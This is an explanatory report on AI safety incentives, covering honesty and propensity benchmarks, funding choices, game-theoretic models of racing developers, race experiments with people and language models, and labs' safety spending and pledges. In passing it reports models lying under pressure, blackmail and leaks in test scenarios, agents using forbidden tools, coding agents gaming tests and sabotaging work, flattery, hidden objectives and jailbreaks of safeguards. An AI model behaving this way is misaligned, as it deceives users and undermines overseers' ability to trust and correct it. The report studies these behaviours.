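*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. The researchers gave each model a task that pressured it to say something false, such as drafting a misleading press statement, then asked it about the same fact in neutral terms. They counted a lie only if the model's statement under pressure contradicted its neutral answer, so an honest mistake did not count. Across 27 models, training compute had an 87.3% correlation with accuracy and a −59.9% correlation with honesty. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%.

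Several of the same people worked on both studies, so the second isn't fully independent support for the first. The link between scale and dishonesty also doesn't always hold. *Lies We Can See* (2026) ran the public part of the test on 12 models, and GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored high on honesty. The MASK researchers had already suggested that high scores came from developers' design decisions and fine-tuning, so later developers may have trained their models to be more honest.

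In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), an independent group, found mixed results. They measured the knowledge of about 20 models released in 2024 and 2025. Knowledge had a correlation of 60% with success at customer-service tasks, −44% with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 8% with resisting jailbreaks. When they roughly doubled the number of models, the correlation became −16% for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 34% for resisting jailbreaks, though both changes were small enough to be due to chance.

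This supports the claim that capability doesn't reliably bring safety, but it also shows how much a correlation can depend on the choice of models. Wang and colleagues found that models from different companies could have similar knowledge but quite different safety scores, which suggests that developers have some control over how safe their models are. They also found that the metric for R-Judge, which asks models to spot unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents at work, is badly flawed, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models they tested. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found significant shortcomings in how they measure risk.

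Some newer tests try to keep an agent's capability from affecting the result. In *PropensityBench* (2025), an agent can finish its task with a safe tool or with a harmful one that its instructions forbid. The safe tool always fails, and messages put the agent under growing pressure to finish. Using the harmful tool takes no special skill, so the test mostly measures whether the agent is willing to use it.

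### Safety that every developer wants

Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, sees the commercial success of RLHF as an example to follow. No law requires RLHF, but a developer that didn't use it would be at a disadvantage. Gleave (2025), in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, notes that developers in several countries are at or near the frontier, and that criminals will choose whichever model has the weakest safeguards. He wants researchers to invent safety techniques so good that everyone will adopt them even without widespread international regulation.

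This plan is attractive because it doesn't depend on governments or on companies' goodwill. A safety technique that improved the product would have a negative alignment tax, and even a reckless developer would want it. Better information could extend the plan to more kinds of safety. Gleave thinks many people would accept a slightly less capable model if it didn't lie about having finished a task, but they can't see how models compare. If they could, developers would compete on honesty.

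However, customers can only reward what they notice, and they sometimes like the wrong things. In 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw a version of one of its models because it flattered users so heavily that it made the news. Milder flattery may help sales. Customers are even less able to punish a hidden objective, because the model may behave perfectly until it acts on that objective. Gleave points out that such an objective could emerge by accident in training, or that someone at the company, perhaps even the chief executive, could put it there. A company can't be expected to fund research that would catch its chief executive doing this.

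Preparing for loss of control has the same problem. A company that works out how to shut down thousands of copies of a rogue system may never use the plan, and its customers will see no improvement in the meantime.

### What outside money should pay for

Outside money does the most good when it pays for work that developers wouldn't have done otherwise. Suppose a fund gives a developer $10 million to make its models better at following instructions. If the developer would have spent $9 million on this anyway, it can move that money elsewhere, and the grant adds only $1 million of research. A $10 million grant for detecting hidden goals would add $9 million if the developer would otherwise have spent $1 million on that work. The first grant might even widen the gap between capability and safety, because the developer can spend the freed $9 million on capability.

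A funder can therefore ask whether a developer that cared only about profit would pay for the research within, say, two years. If so, the funder should usually leave it to the developer. Otherwise, the funder still has to ask what harm to outsiders the research could prevent, because such a developer wouldn't pay for useless research either.

Where a decent benchmark exists, the funder can also check whether a new method improves safety more than the capability gain that comes with it would alone. Suppose the method raises a model's safety score from 60 to 70 but also makes the model more capable, and a capability gain of that size usually adds 8 points to the safety score. Then only about 2 points come from anything specific to safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues warn that researchers tend to stop controlling for capability once a benchmark becomes popular. They also observe that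 researchers have a reason to describe capability work as safety when they apply for grants, just as a developer might relabel product work to meet a quota. A funder could require grantees to report both safety and capability scores.

Research on coding agents that cheat is a borderline case. Gleave describes agents that altered code so that it passed its tests without doing the job. Customers dislike this, and companies have already put a lot of effort into stopping it, so reducing everyday cheating doesn't need a grant. But researchers at Anthropic found that a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also sabotaged other work to make future cheating easier. Customers would have trouble noticing this sabotage, and it could corrupt the alignment research that developers hope to automate. Outside money would be much better spent on studying why cheating leads to sabotage and how to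 detect it.

Safeguards against biological weapons are also a borderline case. Few customers ask for them, but OpenAI and Anthropic have reputations to protect and have added them to their models. Gleave's team still found ways around the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 within a week or two of starting. The companies can afford to fix their products, so routine repairs would fail the test.

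Open-weight models are different because anyone can download one and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer earns little by making this harder. Gleave wants more research on safeguards that survive tampering, and thinks removing dangerous material from the data before training is promising. This work passes the test if the researchers let skilled people try to retrain the model and report how long the safeguards last.

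## Why competing developers choose speed over safety

Even a company that wants to avoid a catastrophe may conclude that if it slowed down, its rivals would not, so it would lose the market and the world would be hardly any safer. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show when this reasoning is sound.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of capability, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (perfect safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. The other teams' precautions don't affect the risk because those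 teams never finish their AI.

Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it puts on a rival's safe victory depends on the enmity between them. If enmity is 0, the team is as happy for the rival to win as to win itself, and if enmity is 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5. If the leader picks a safety level of 0.6, its rival can win by choosing a level just below 0.4. That gives the rival almost a 40% chance of an outcome worth 1. Letting the leader win would give it a 60% chance of an outcome worth only 0.5, which is the same as a 30% chance of its own victory. The rival therefore cuts its precautions and wins. To stay ahead, the leader has to lower its own safety level to 0.4, at which point the rival gains nothing by overtaking. The most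 safety a leader can afford is

safety level = lead ÷ enmity

up to the maximum of 1. In this example, the probability of disaster is at least 60%. With an enmity of 1 it would be at least 80%, but with an enmity of 0.2 the leader could afford perfect safety.

With more teams, the leader usually has a smaller lead. If each team's capability is a random value from the same range, with all values equally likely, the better of two teams leads by a third of that range on average, and the best of five leads the runner-up by a sixth. *Racing to the precipice* concludes that more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. When skill varies widely, cutting precautions seldom changes who wins.

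Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger increases as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. A team that doesn't know where it stands may give up safety without changing whether it wins. A team that knows a rival is just behind can work out how much safety to give up to stay ahead. However, each team in this model chooses only once, so it can't watch a rival slow down and do the same.

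### Responding to a rival's speed

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the maximum). The safety threshold rises at a constant rate *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the companies do. There is no risk of disaster while the capability frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both companies face a hazard that may grow with the gap, and a disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

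A company's profit rises at rate *α* with its own capability and falls at rate *β* with its rival's, where *α* is larger than *β*. So if both advance together, each company's profit grows at rate *α* − *β*. The companies can also pace themselves by developing at speed *g*, which keeps the frontier exactly on the threshold.

Fudenberg and Koh looked for equilibria, in which neither company can gain by changing its strategy if the other doesn't. The result depends on how dangerous racing is, which they summarise as the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much to a company as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise.

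| Effective hazard | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing only |

The two limits are what a company loses by slowing down together with its rival and by slowing down alone. When both companies pace, each advances 1 − *g* more slowly than it could and loses *α* − *β* for each unit of progress given up. If the hazard would harm them less than this loss, they would rather race. A company that paces while its rival races loses more, *α* per unit, because the rival gives up nothing in return. Racing stops being an equilibrium only when the hazard outweighs this larger loss.

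In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard of 0.9 puts the companies in the middle region. At the example's discount rate, pacing together from a tie on the threshold would be worth 0.40 times a company's initial yearly profit, compared with 0.345 for racing. But a company with a small lead can't achieve this alone if its rival always races. If it paced until the rival caught up and then raced again, it would get 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it gets by racing immediately.

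The outcome therefore depends on what the companies expect of each other. They can sustain pacing if each promises to slow down as long as the other does, and to race forever if the other starts racing. The promise is believable because racing is the best response to a rival that races.

Whether tied companies race also depends on how far the frontier is above the threshold. If it is a little above, they can pause until safety catches up. If it is far above, both prefer to race, because the pause would be long and the danger would continue throughout. Companies that put off cooperating may therefore find later that it no longer benefits them.

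In the lowest region, both companies are better off racing, even though this endangers everyone else, so better communication or more trust wouldn't help. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies took some of society's losses into account.

### Fast safety progress and hidden capabilities

Faster safety progress makes pacing more attractive, because a company on the threshold gives up less by staying there. But Fudenberg and Koh found that if the hazard rises in proportion to the gap between capability and safety, racing doesn't disappear even when safety research moves almost as fast as capability research possibly can.

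Suppose *g* is 0.99. A company that races instead of pacing gains only 0.01 units of capability a year, but it also widens the gap by only 0.01 units a year, so racing brings little benefit and adds little danger. Both shrink as *g* approaches 1, and if the hazard rises gently enough with the gap, racing remains an equilibrium however close *g* gets. But if even a small step beyond existing safety knowledge immediately created a fixed amount of danger, the benefit would shrink while the danger stayed the same, and racing would stop being an equilibrium once *g* got close enough to 1.

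Each company also needs to see what the other is doing. In another version of the model, each company's new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before it deploys them. A company that has agreed to pace can secretly race during that time. With *g* at 0.5 and a delay of half a year, it gains a lead of a quarter of a unit before its rival notices. The rival can then start racing, but both have the same top speed, so it can't catch up unless the cheater slows down.

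Pacing fails at a low hazard however short the delay, and it can survive any delay when the hazard is above the upper limit. Between those two levels, if the hazard never rises above a certain point, pacing is possible only when the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, as METR's staff did at Anthropic, could shorten the delay. The calculation assumes that hidden systems create no danger until the company deploys them. If they could do damage during testing, secrecy would be worse than it is in the model.

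In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, information increases danger because a team can use it only to decide how many precautions to drop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can also use it to catch and punish a rival that speeds up. Publishing capability levels is therefore much more likely to help if developers have an agreement to enforce, or can at least respond to each other in time.

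### How much the prize matters

A developer might race because it wants to be first, or because a catastrophe would mostly hurt others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate these reasons.

The model follows three developers from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research, uses 5% for safety research, and serves customers with the rest. Total computing power doubles every six months, so capability keeps advancing even if the research share is small. Safety knowledge grows at a steady rate, and one year's worth reduces the hazard to 36% of what it would otherwise have been.

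A catastrophe at any of the three developers wipes out all of them. If they survive, one developer wins half of the industry's value as a prize, and all three share the other half equally. A developer that arrives earlier is more likely, but not certain, to win the prize. One that arrives a year ahead of two tied rivals wins it 55% of the time.

In Gan's argument, one more month of delay lowers a developer's expected profits by 0.25% because they arrive later and by another 2.5% because the developer is less likely to win the prize, or 2.75% in all. The delay also gives it some protection from catastrophe, but only a third as much as if all three developers slowed down. It will therefore delay only if a month's delay by everyone would reduce the total hazard by at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%. If a common rule slowed all three equally, nobody's odds of winning would change, so a reduction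 of 0.25% would justify the month.

In general, with *N* developers, the reduction needed is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how strongly a head start improves the odds and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. Gan uses 3, 0.25%, 0.075 and 0.5. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 of the 8.25 percentage points, discounting for 0.25 and the hazard externality for 0.5. The hazard externality here includes only the danger that each developer creates for the other two. Gan leaves out everyone else's losses, so even the common rule is only what the developers would choose for their own benefit.

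| | Computing power spent on capability research | Time taken | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Without the hazard externality | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

(The 37 months comes from putting a 3.1% share into Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

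A common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first accounts for 63 of those points, or 91%. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the probability to 33%, so removing the contest afterward accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The contest's average share over both orders is 65%.

The order matters because each force strengthens the other. A developer that counts only a third of the danger gives its gains from speed, including better odds of winning the prize, three times as much weight against that danger. Taking away either force therefore removes much of the reason to race.

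The split also depends on how dangerous racing is. Gan repeated the calculation with a 25% probability of catastrophe instead of 75%. Competition for the prize then accounted for 69% of the difference when Gan removed it first and 20% when Gan removed it second, an average of 44%. Competition for the prize is therefore the main reason for racing only if the danger is very high.

### More developers, open publication and acting alone

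Adding developers makes the race faster in Gan's model. Two developers devote 11% of their computing power to capability research, three devote 50%, and four devote 95%, which is all that remains after safety research. Each additional developer gives the others another rival to take the prize from and reduces each one's share of the loss from a catastrophe.

This comparison holds the industry's total danger at any given research share constant, however many developers there are. Gan also tried letting each developer add its own fixed amount of danger. Developers may then race less hard as their number grows, but total risk still rose with each added developer, from one to five. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, whom Gan cites, divided a fixed pool of resources among more developers and also found a shift towards speed. A merger would have drawbacks that none of these models include,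 such as higher prices.

If all three developers published their capability findings immediately, they would slow down to the same pace as under a common rule. None of them could get ahead, so there would be no contest. Each developer's research would also bring the danger closer for all of them equally, so each developer would weigh the full danger against its own gain.

Publishing capability research could remove the reason to race only if developers published everything immediately. A developer that waited six months would have a six-month head start, and one that kept its best ideas secret would have reason to race again. Published findings would also help foreign developers. The model gives no reason for a company that is ahead to agree to publish. Still, it shows why publishing capability research is different from disclosing how capable an AI system is, since knowing that a rival is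 ahead doesn't help anyone catch up.

One developer acting alone achieves much less than a common rule would. If one of the three cuts its research share from 50% to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction under a common rule. When one developer makes a smaller cut, it achieves a similar fraction of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three.

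The rivals slow down somewhat in this example, although the usual fear is that they would speed up. With one competitor nearly out of the race, each of the others has a better chance of winning the prize and therefore more to lose from a catastrophe. This depends on the prize being large, and with a smaller prize, modest restraint by one developer would make the others race harder.

Gan also found that a voluntary promise by all three to follow the common rule wouldn't last, because each could gain by speeding up again. Developers in this model make a single, permanent choice of research share, so they can't punish a rival that breaks its promise. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can punish such a rival, which is why pacing is sometimes an equilibrium without outside enforcement.

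### Where Gan's numbers come from

The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan chose other numbers, such as the size of the prize, as plausible assumptions, and none of these figures is a forecast.

Gan assumed that racing developers would spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, and from this inferred how strong the contest must be. Discounting and the hazard externality could explain very little of this behaviour, so Gan attributed the rest to the contest. If developers actually race for other reasons, such as overconfidence or a belief that the danger is small, the model overstates the effect of the prize.

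The calibration fails if the full-speed race lasts less than about 13 months, because no contest strength then makes 50% an equilibrium. A shorter race packs the same total danger into fewer months, so a developer can avoid more of it by getting through them quickly. In a nine-month race, a developer whose rivals chose 50% would do better by either almost stopping or going as fast as possible. Developers in short races still have an incentive to race. When Gan kept the contest at its original strength, developers in races of nine or 12 months spent the maximum 95% on capability research.

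The calibration also fails if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, because discounting and the hazard externality would then push developers beyond 50% even without a contest. When the contest is the first factor removed, its share of the difference falls from 58% at a probability of 20% to 35% at 15% and zero at the limit. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median probabilities of 5 to 10%. Those estimates aren't specifically about a race at full speed, so they aren't directly comparable, but someone who puts the probability at full speed around 10% can't use this model to argue that the prize is the main problem.

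The benefit of delay also depends on safety knowledge growing while capability research slows. If safety researchers learned nothing in the extra time, even a common rule wouldn't slow developers down. Gan also assumes that safety researchers learn equally fast whatever the models can do. Anyone who thinks safety research needs frontier models would dispute this.

### People playing developers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. The 340 participants who completed the experiment were recruited online, and each played one company against one other person. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the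 last.

Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more points in each round, whatever the opponent chose. Against a Safe opponent, a player earned 2.4 points for Unsafe and 1 for Safe, and against an Unsafe opponent, 2 for Unsafe and 0.6 for Safe. The player who had moved furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them.

However, a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the fraction of the player's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that Fernández Domingos and Han set at 10%, 60% or 90% for different groups. With a maximum of 90%, two players who always chose Unsafe for nine rounds would expect 6.8 points each, compared with 59 if they always chose Safe. With a maximum of 10%, they would expect 61.2 each from always choosing Unsafe.

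After the first round, players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han found no clear difference between 60% and 90%, though they had predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often at 90%. They added the 10% group later. Contrary to their expectations, players' willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices.

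In the experiment's main analysis, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were roughly twice as high when the opponent had just done so. But in the type of analysis planned before the experiment, which allows for differences between pairs of players, the association was weaker and fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step the player was behind. This result was only just statistically significant, and only when the researchers controlled for the player's first choice. After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe, the estimates instead linked being ahead to more Unsafe choices. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these associations do not prove that one choice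 caused the next.

The game also differs from the models in that a setback hurt only the winner, so it tested whether people would risk their own earnings to get ahead, not whether they would endanger everyone. The players weren't running AI companies and had only a few pounds at stake. Still, the experiment suggests that people can keep taking risks even when the penalty gets much harsher, and that they may copy a rival's recklessness.

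### Language models playing developers

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), again including Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the same game to language models. In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. Three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83%. The human players had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time, but their choices varied much more between people than most models' choices did between games.

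A model can choose a move without understanding the game, so the researchers first tested an eighth model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules. It recalled them correctly 97.4% of the time, but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22.2% of the time and calculated the expected winnings correctly only 16.7% of the time. In another test, giving the players the correct arithmetic for each round raised the rate of Unsafe choices from 52.0% to 60.8%. Retelling the game as a different story with the same rules could also change the choices.

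Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five companies. With ordinary instructions, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33.1% of the time when it was last and 19.7% when it was leading or tied for the lead. When the researchers told it to act as an executive with a strong appetite for risk, it instead chose Unsafe more often when leading (63.2%) than when last (50.2%). The number of companies had no consistent effect.

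These results are poor evidence of how human executives would behave. They could matter if developers let AI systems advise on such decisions, since the advice might depend on which model developers ask and how they describe the situation. The results also don't support a general rule that competitors take more risks when they fall behind.

### What the models leave out

Customers don't reward safety in any of the three theoretical models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, profits depend only on capability, and Gan's leaves out what developers earn from customers during the race. In *ai arms race*, a LessWrong forum discussion of Armstrong and colleagues' paper, a commenter objected that teams may need some safety for their systems to work in the real world. This objection applies much more to reliability than to research on hidden goals.

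The models also leave out small accidents. Either nothing goes wrong or a catastrophe ends the business, whereas a real company can lose customers, lawsuits and its reputation over something much less serious. Fernández Domingos and Han mention reputation and regulation among the things missing from their experiment. A company that expects to lose a large contract after an embarrassing failure has more reason to be careful than the developers in the models. A frightening accident might also convince rivals that racing is more dangerous than they thought, which could make pacing possible in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

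Each developer in these models is a single decision-maker, but in practice it depends on researchers, some of whom may refuse to do the work. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, which Fudenberg and Koh cite, asking the American government to back joint work with other countries on ways to control how fast frontier AI advances. A company that risked losing its best researchers would have less reason to race. But the signatories asked for collective action, not for their own employers to stop alone, which is consistent with Gan's result that one developer can achieve little.

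Foreign rivals make agreement harder. A rule that applied to three American developers would leave out a competitor in China, so it might work more like restraint by only some developers than like Gan's common rule. How much this matters depends on how far behind the outsider is. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, a high enough shared danger could support restraint between the two countries too. But they assume that both sides are equally fast and that each can eventually see what the other has done.

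In Gan's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's, developers can choose how fast to develop capability, but not how much to spend on safety. These models help explain why companies go too fast, but not why they spend so little on alignment research. Only Armstrong and colleagues' model lets teams give up precautions directly. When Gan simulated a compulsory 25% safety share, the probability of catastrophe fell, but developers used the extra safety to race faster. The White House Accord of September 2026 calls for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so it also leaves the incentive to race in place.

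### Which conclusions hold across the models

In all three theoretical models, developers can race even when each would be better off if they all slowed down. This can happen even if they are rational and care about their own survival, as long as being ahead gives them something they would lose by slowing down alone. Gan reaches this result with quite different assumptions about how developers choose their speed than Fudenberg and Koh do, so it doesn't depend on any particular number.

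Armstrong et al. and Gan agree that more competitors tend to increase the danger, but the support for this is mainly theoretical. Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two companies, so it can't be used to test this, and the experiments with language models showed no steady trend.

The models differ more on what one careful developer can achieve. In Gan's model, a single developer can remove roughly a quarter of the danger that a common rule would remove. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a leader that slows down can bring about lasting safety if its rival is willing to do the same, but gains nothing if the rival is determined to race. The outcome depends on whether rivals can see the restraint and have reason to match it, so checking what a developer is doing is almost as important as its promise to slow down.

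## What developers spend on safety, and what became of their pledges

Frontier developers publish very little about what they spend on safety, and the few figures they give measure different things. Their promises are easier to find. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to alignment, and Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind, but neither promise lasted three years.

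### One week at Anthropic

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post of 17 September 2026, Anthropic estimated that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in the week of 13–20 July went to safety work. That work included alignment, evaluation and interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model), according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). In research carried out by AI agents, the share was 12%.

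Anthropic called these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally, as The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports. This choice could change the reported share a lot. If 6% of a company's research computing is clearly for safety and another 10% serves both aims equally, the company would report 6% under Anthropic's rule, 11% if it split the shared work evenly, and 16% if it counted all the shared work as safety.

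News outlets disagreed about what Anthropic had measured. The Business Times and Infobae treated the 12% as safety's share of the computing used by AI agents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gave it as the share of all research computing that went to AI-driven research. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that 6 to 12% of computing went to "safety monitoring", which is only one kind of safety work.

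If The Business Times and Infobae are right, the share in the rest of Anthropic's research was below 6%. For example, if agents used a quarter of the research computing, the share in the other three quarters would have been 4%.

One week is also a short sample. A large training run can take up much of a company's research computing, so safety's share could fall in the week the run starts even if the safety teams use as much computing as before. Anthropic also pointed out that safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model. Its safety teams may therefore account for a much larger share of its researchers than of its computing.

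### What the prospectus adds

Anthropic's prospectus gives a better idea of total spending. Computing and infrastructure cost the company $7.33 billion in 2025, three times as much as in 2024 and more than half of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). In the first half of 2026 they cost $8.95 billion, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, The Indian Express reports.

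Anthropic uses this computing both to develop models and to run Claude for customers, so multiplying the bill by 6% would greatly overstate what it spends on safety. Assuming the July week was typical, safety work used about $270 million of computing in six months if research took half of the total, or about $130 million if research took a quarter. These estimates exclude salaries.

### A constant share of a growing budget

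Anthropic's computing bill nearly quadrupled in a year. Suppose a developer starts with a research budget of $1 billion, quadruples it every year, and always spends 6% on safety and the rest on capability.

| Year | Research budget | Safety research | Capability research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | $0.06 billion | $0.94 billion |
| 2 | $4 billion | $0.24 billion | $3.76 billion |
| 3 | $16 billion | $0.96 billion | $15.04 billion |
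| 4 | $64 billion | $3.84 billion | $60.16 billion |

By the fourth year, the developer could truthfully announce that it spends 64 times as much on safety as it did at the start. But its capability spending has grown by the same factor, so it still spends nearly $16 on capability for every dollar on safety.

Research doesn't speed up in proportion to its budget. If each quadrupling of the budget doubled the speed of both capability and safety research, the gap in knowledge between them would widen twice as fast.

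The absolute amount spent on safety still matters. Some alignment problems may take a fixed amount of work, in which case $3.84 billion could solve many that $60 million couldn't, however much the company spent on capability. A constant share for safety is worrying mainly to the extent that stronger models bring new problems or make old methods fail.

Raising safety's share from 6% to 12% would double the money for safety. At this rate of growth, that money would double within six months even if the share stayed the same, but developers would still spend nearly $16 on capability research for every dollar they spent on safety research. Raising the share would reduce that to a little over $7.

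### Monitoring is a different cost

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. Comparing this with Anthropic's 6% doesn't show which company cares more about safety, because OpenAI's figure covers watching AI systems as they work, while most of what Anthropic counted was research. A company could monitor every action its models take without doing any alignment research.

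The percentages also have different denominators. Anthropic's 6% is a share of a total, while OpenAI's 20% is what monitoring adds to the computing a task already uses. If a task uses 100 units of computing without monitoring and 120 with it, monitoring accounts for about 17% of the new total.

A higher figure is not necessarily better, either. Monitoring is an alignment tax, and if OpenAI found a way to catch the same misbehaviour with half the computing, its overhead would fall to 10% and its models would be just as safe.

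### Counting publications

Papers and blog posts are easier for outsiders to count than computing power. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a January 2026 blog post, covers 59 posts by OpenAI, 86 by Anthropic and 233 papers on Google DeepMind's index. The blogger used a Gemini model to estimate from each title how likely the work was to be about safety, capability or something else. Work counted as safety if the estimated probability of that was above 50%. The blogger then fitted a curve for each company to show how the share of safety work changed over time.

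Safety's share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. The blogger thought Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023, and that someone judging only by recent output might rank it and OpenAI equally.

The decline at Anthropic may be overstated, because the count apparently missed a separate website where the company publishes many of its alignment results. The blogger also suggested that Anthropic's product teams might have started writing more. DeepMind's share looks low partly because it publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its language models.

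Secrecy distorts the count even more. Developers seldom publish research that would help a rival build a better model, but they publish much of their safety research. Suppose a company runs 90 capability projects and 10 safety projects. If it publishes all the safety results and 10 of the capability results, safety makes up half of its publications but a tenth of its work. If it then stops publishing capability research, safety's share of its publications rises to 100%.

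The blogger recommended the AI Safety Index as a much better measure. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, produces the index by asking independent experts to grade companies on matters such as risk assessment, governance and openness. The grades help compare how companies behave, but they don't measure spending, since a company can earn credit for a good emergency plan that took one person a few weeks.

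### Common measures

A company's safety effort can look larger or smaller depending on whether it is measured by computing power, staff or publications. For example, 50 engineers who build monitoring systems might publish nothing but use far more computing power than 50 interpretability researchers who publish constantly.

AI governance researchers have proposed measures that companies and independent organisations could track together. These include the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing, rather than to people; how researchers divide their time; and how often AI systems subvert the controls on them. The aim is to find out how far AI has taken over AI research, whether this speeds up capability more than safety, and whether people can still oversee it.

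Tracking several measures together would make it harder to mislead people with one flattering number. If a company's researchers spent 20% of their time on safety, but agents did most of the research and used 3% of its computing for safety, the staff figure alone would greatly overstate the company's safety effort. A rising capital share would be a sign that staff time no longer reflected where the work was happening.

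These measures don't settle what counts as safety. Companies could at least separately report work that serves both safety and capabilities, so that readers could decide how to count it. They would also have to use the same definitions every year. Anthropic plans to publish its figures regularly, which should make its trend easier to follow even if no other company uses its categories.

### OpenAI's 20%

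In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, led the team with Jan Leike, who also worked on alignment taxes in this period.

The pledge covered only OpenAI's computing power "up to that date", which made it much smaller than the 20% of all OpenAI's computing power that many people remember. If OpenAI's capacity quadrupled every year, a fifth of its 2023 capacity would be 5% of the total after one year, 1.25% after two and 0.3% after three. The wording also didn't specify whether the team would have a fifth of the 2023 machines throughout the four years or a fifth of one year's use spread over all four.

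People familiar with the team told Fortune in 2024 that it didn't get even that, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, less than a year after the announcement, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. He then joined Anthropic.

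OpenAI has disbanded other safety-focused teams, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* reports. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety researchers left because his "vibes" didn't fit much of traditional AI safety.

Researchers at OpenAI have to apply to top executives for computing power, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). People close to the company said that executives often refused researchers who didn't work on language models, or gave them too little to test their ideas. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, disputed the newspaper's account and said that long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's computing power.

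The complaints in The Irish Times, though not specifically about safety, help explain how a promise like the one to the superalignment team can fail without any announcement. If a team has to ask for computing power each month, the executives who promised it 20% can keep giving the next month's supply to something more urgent. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's model on independent benchmarks.

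### Anthropic's promise to pause

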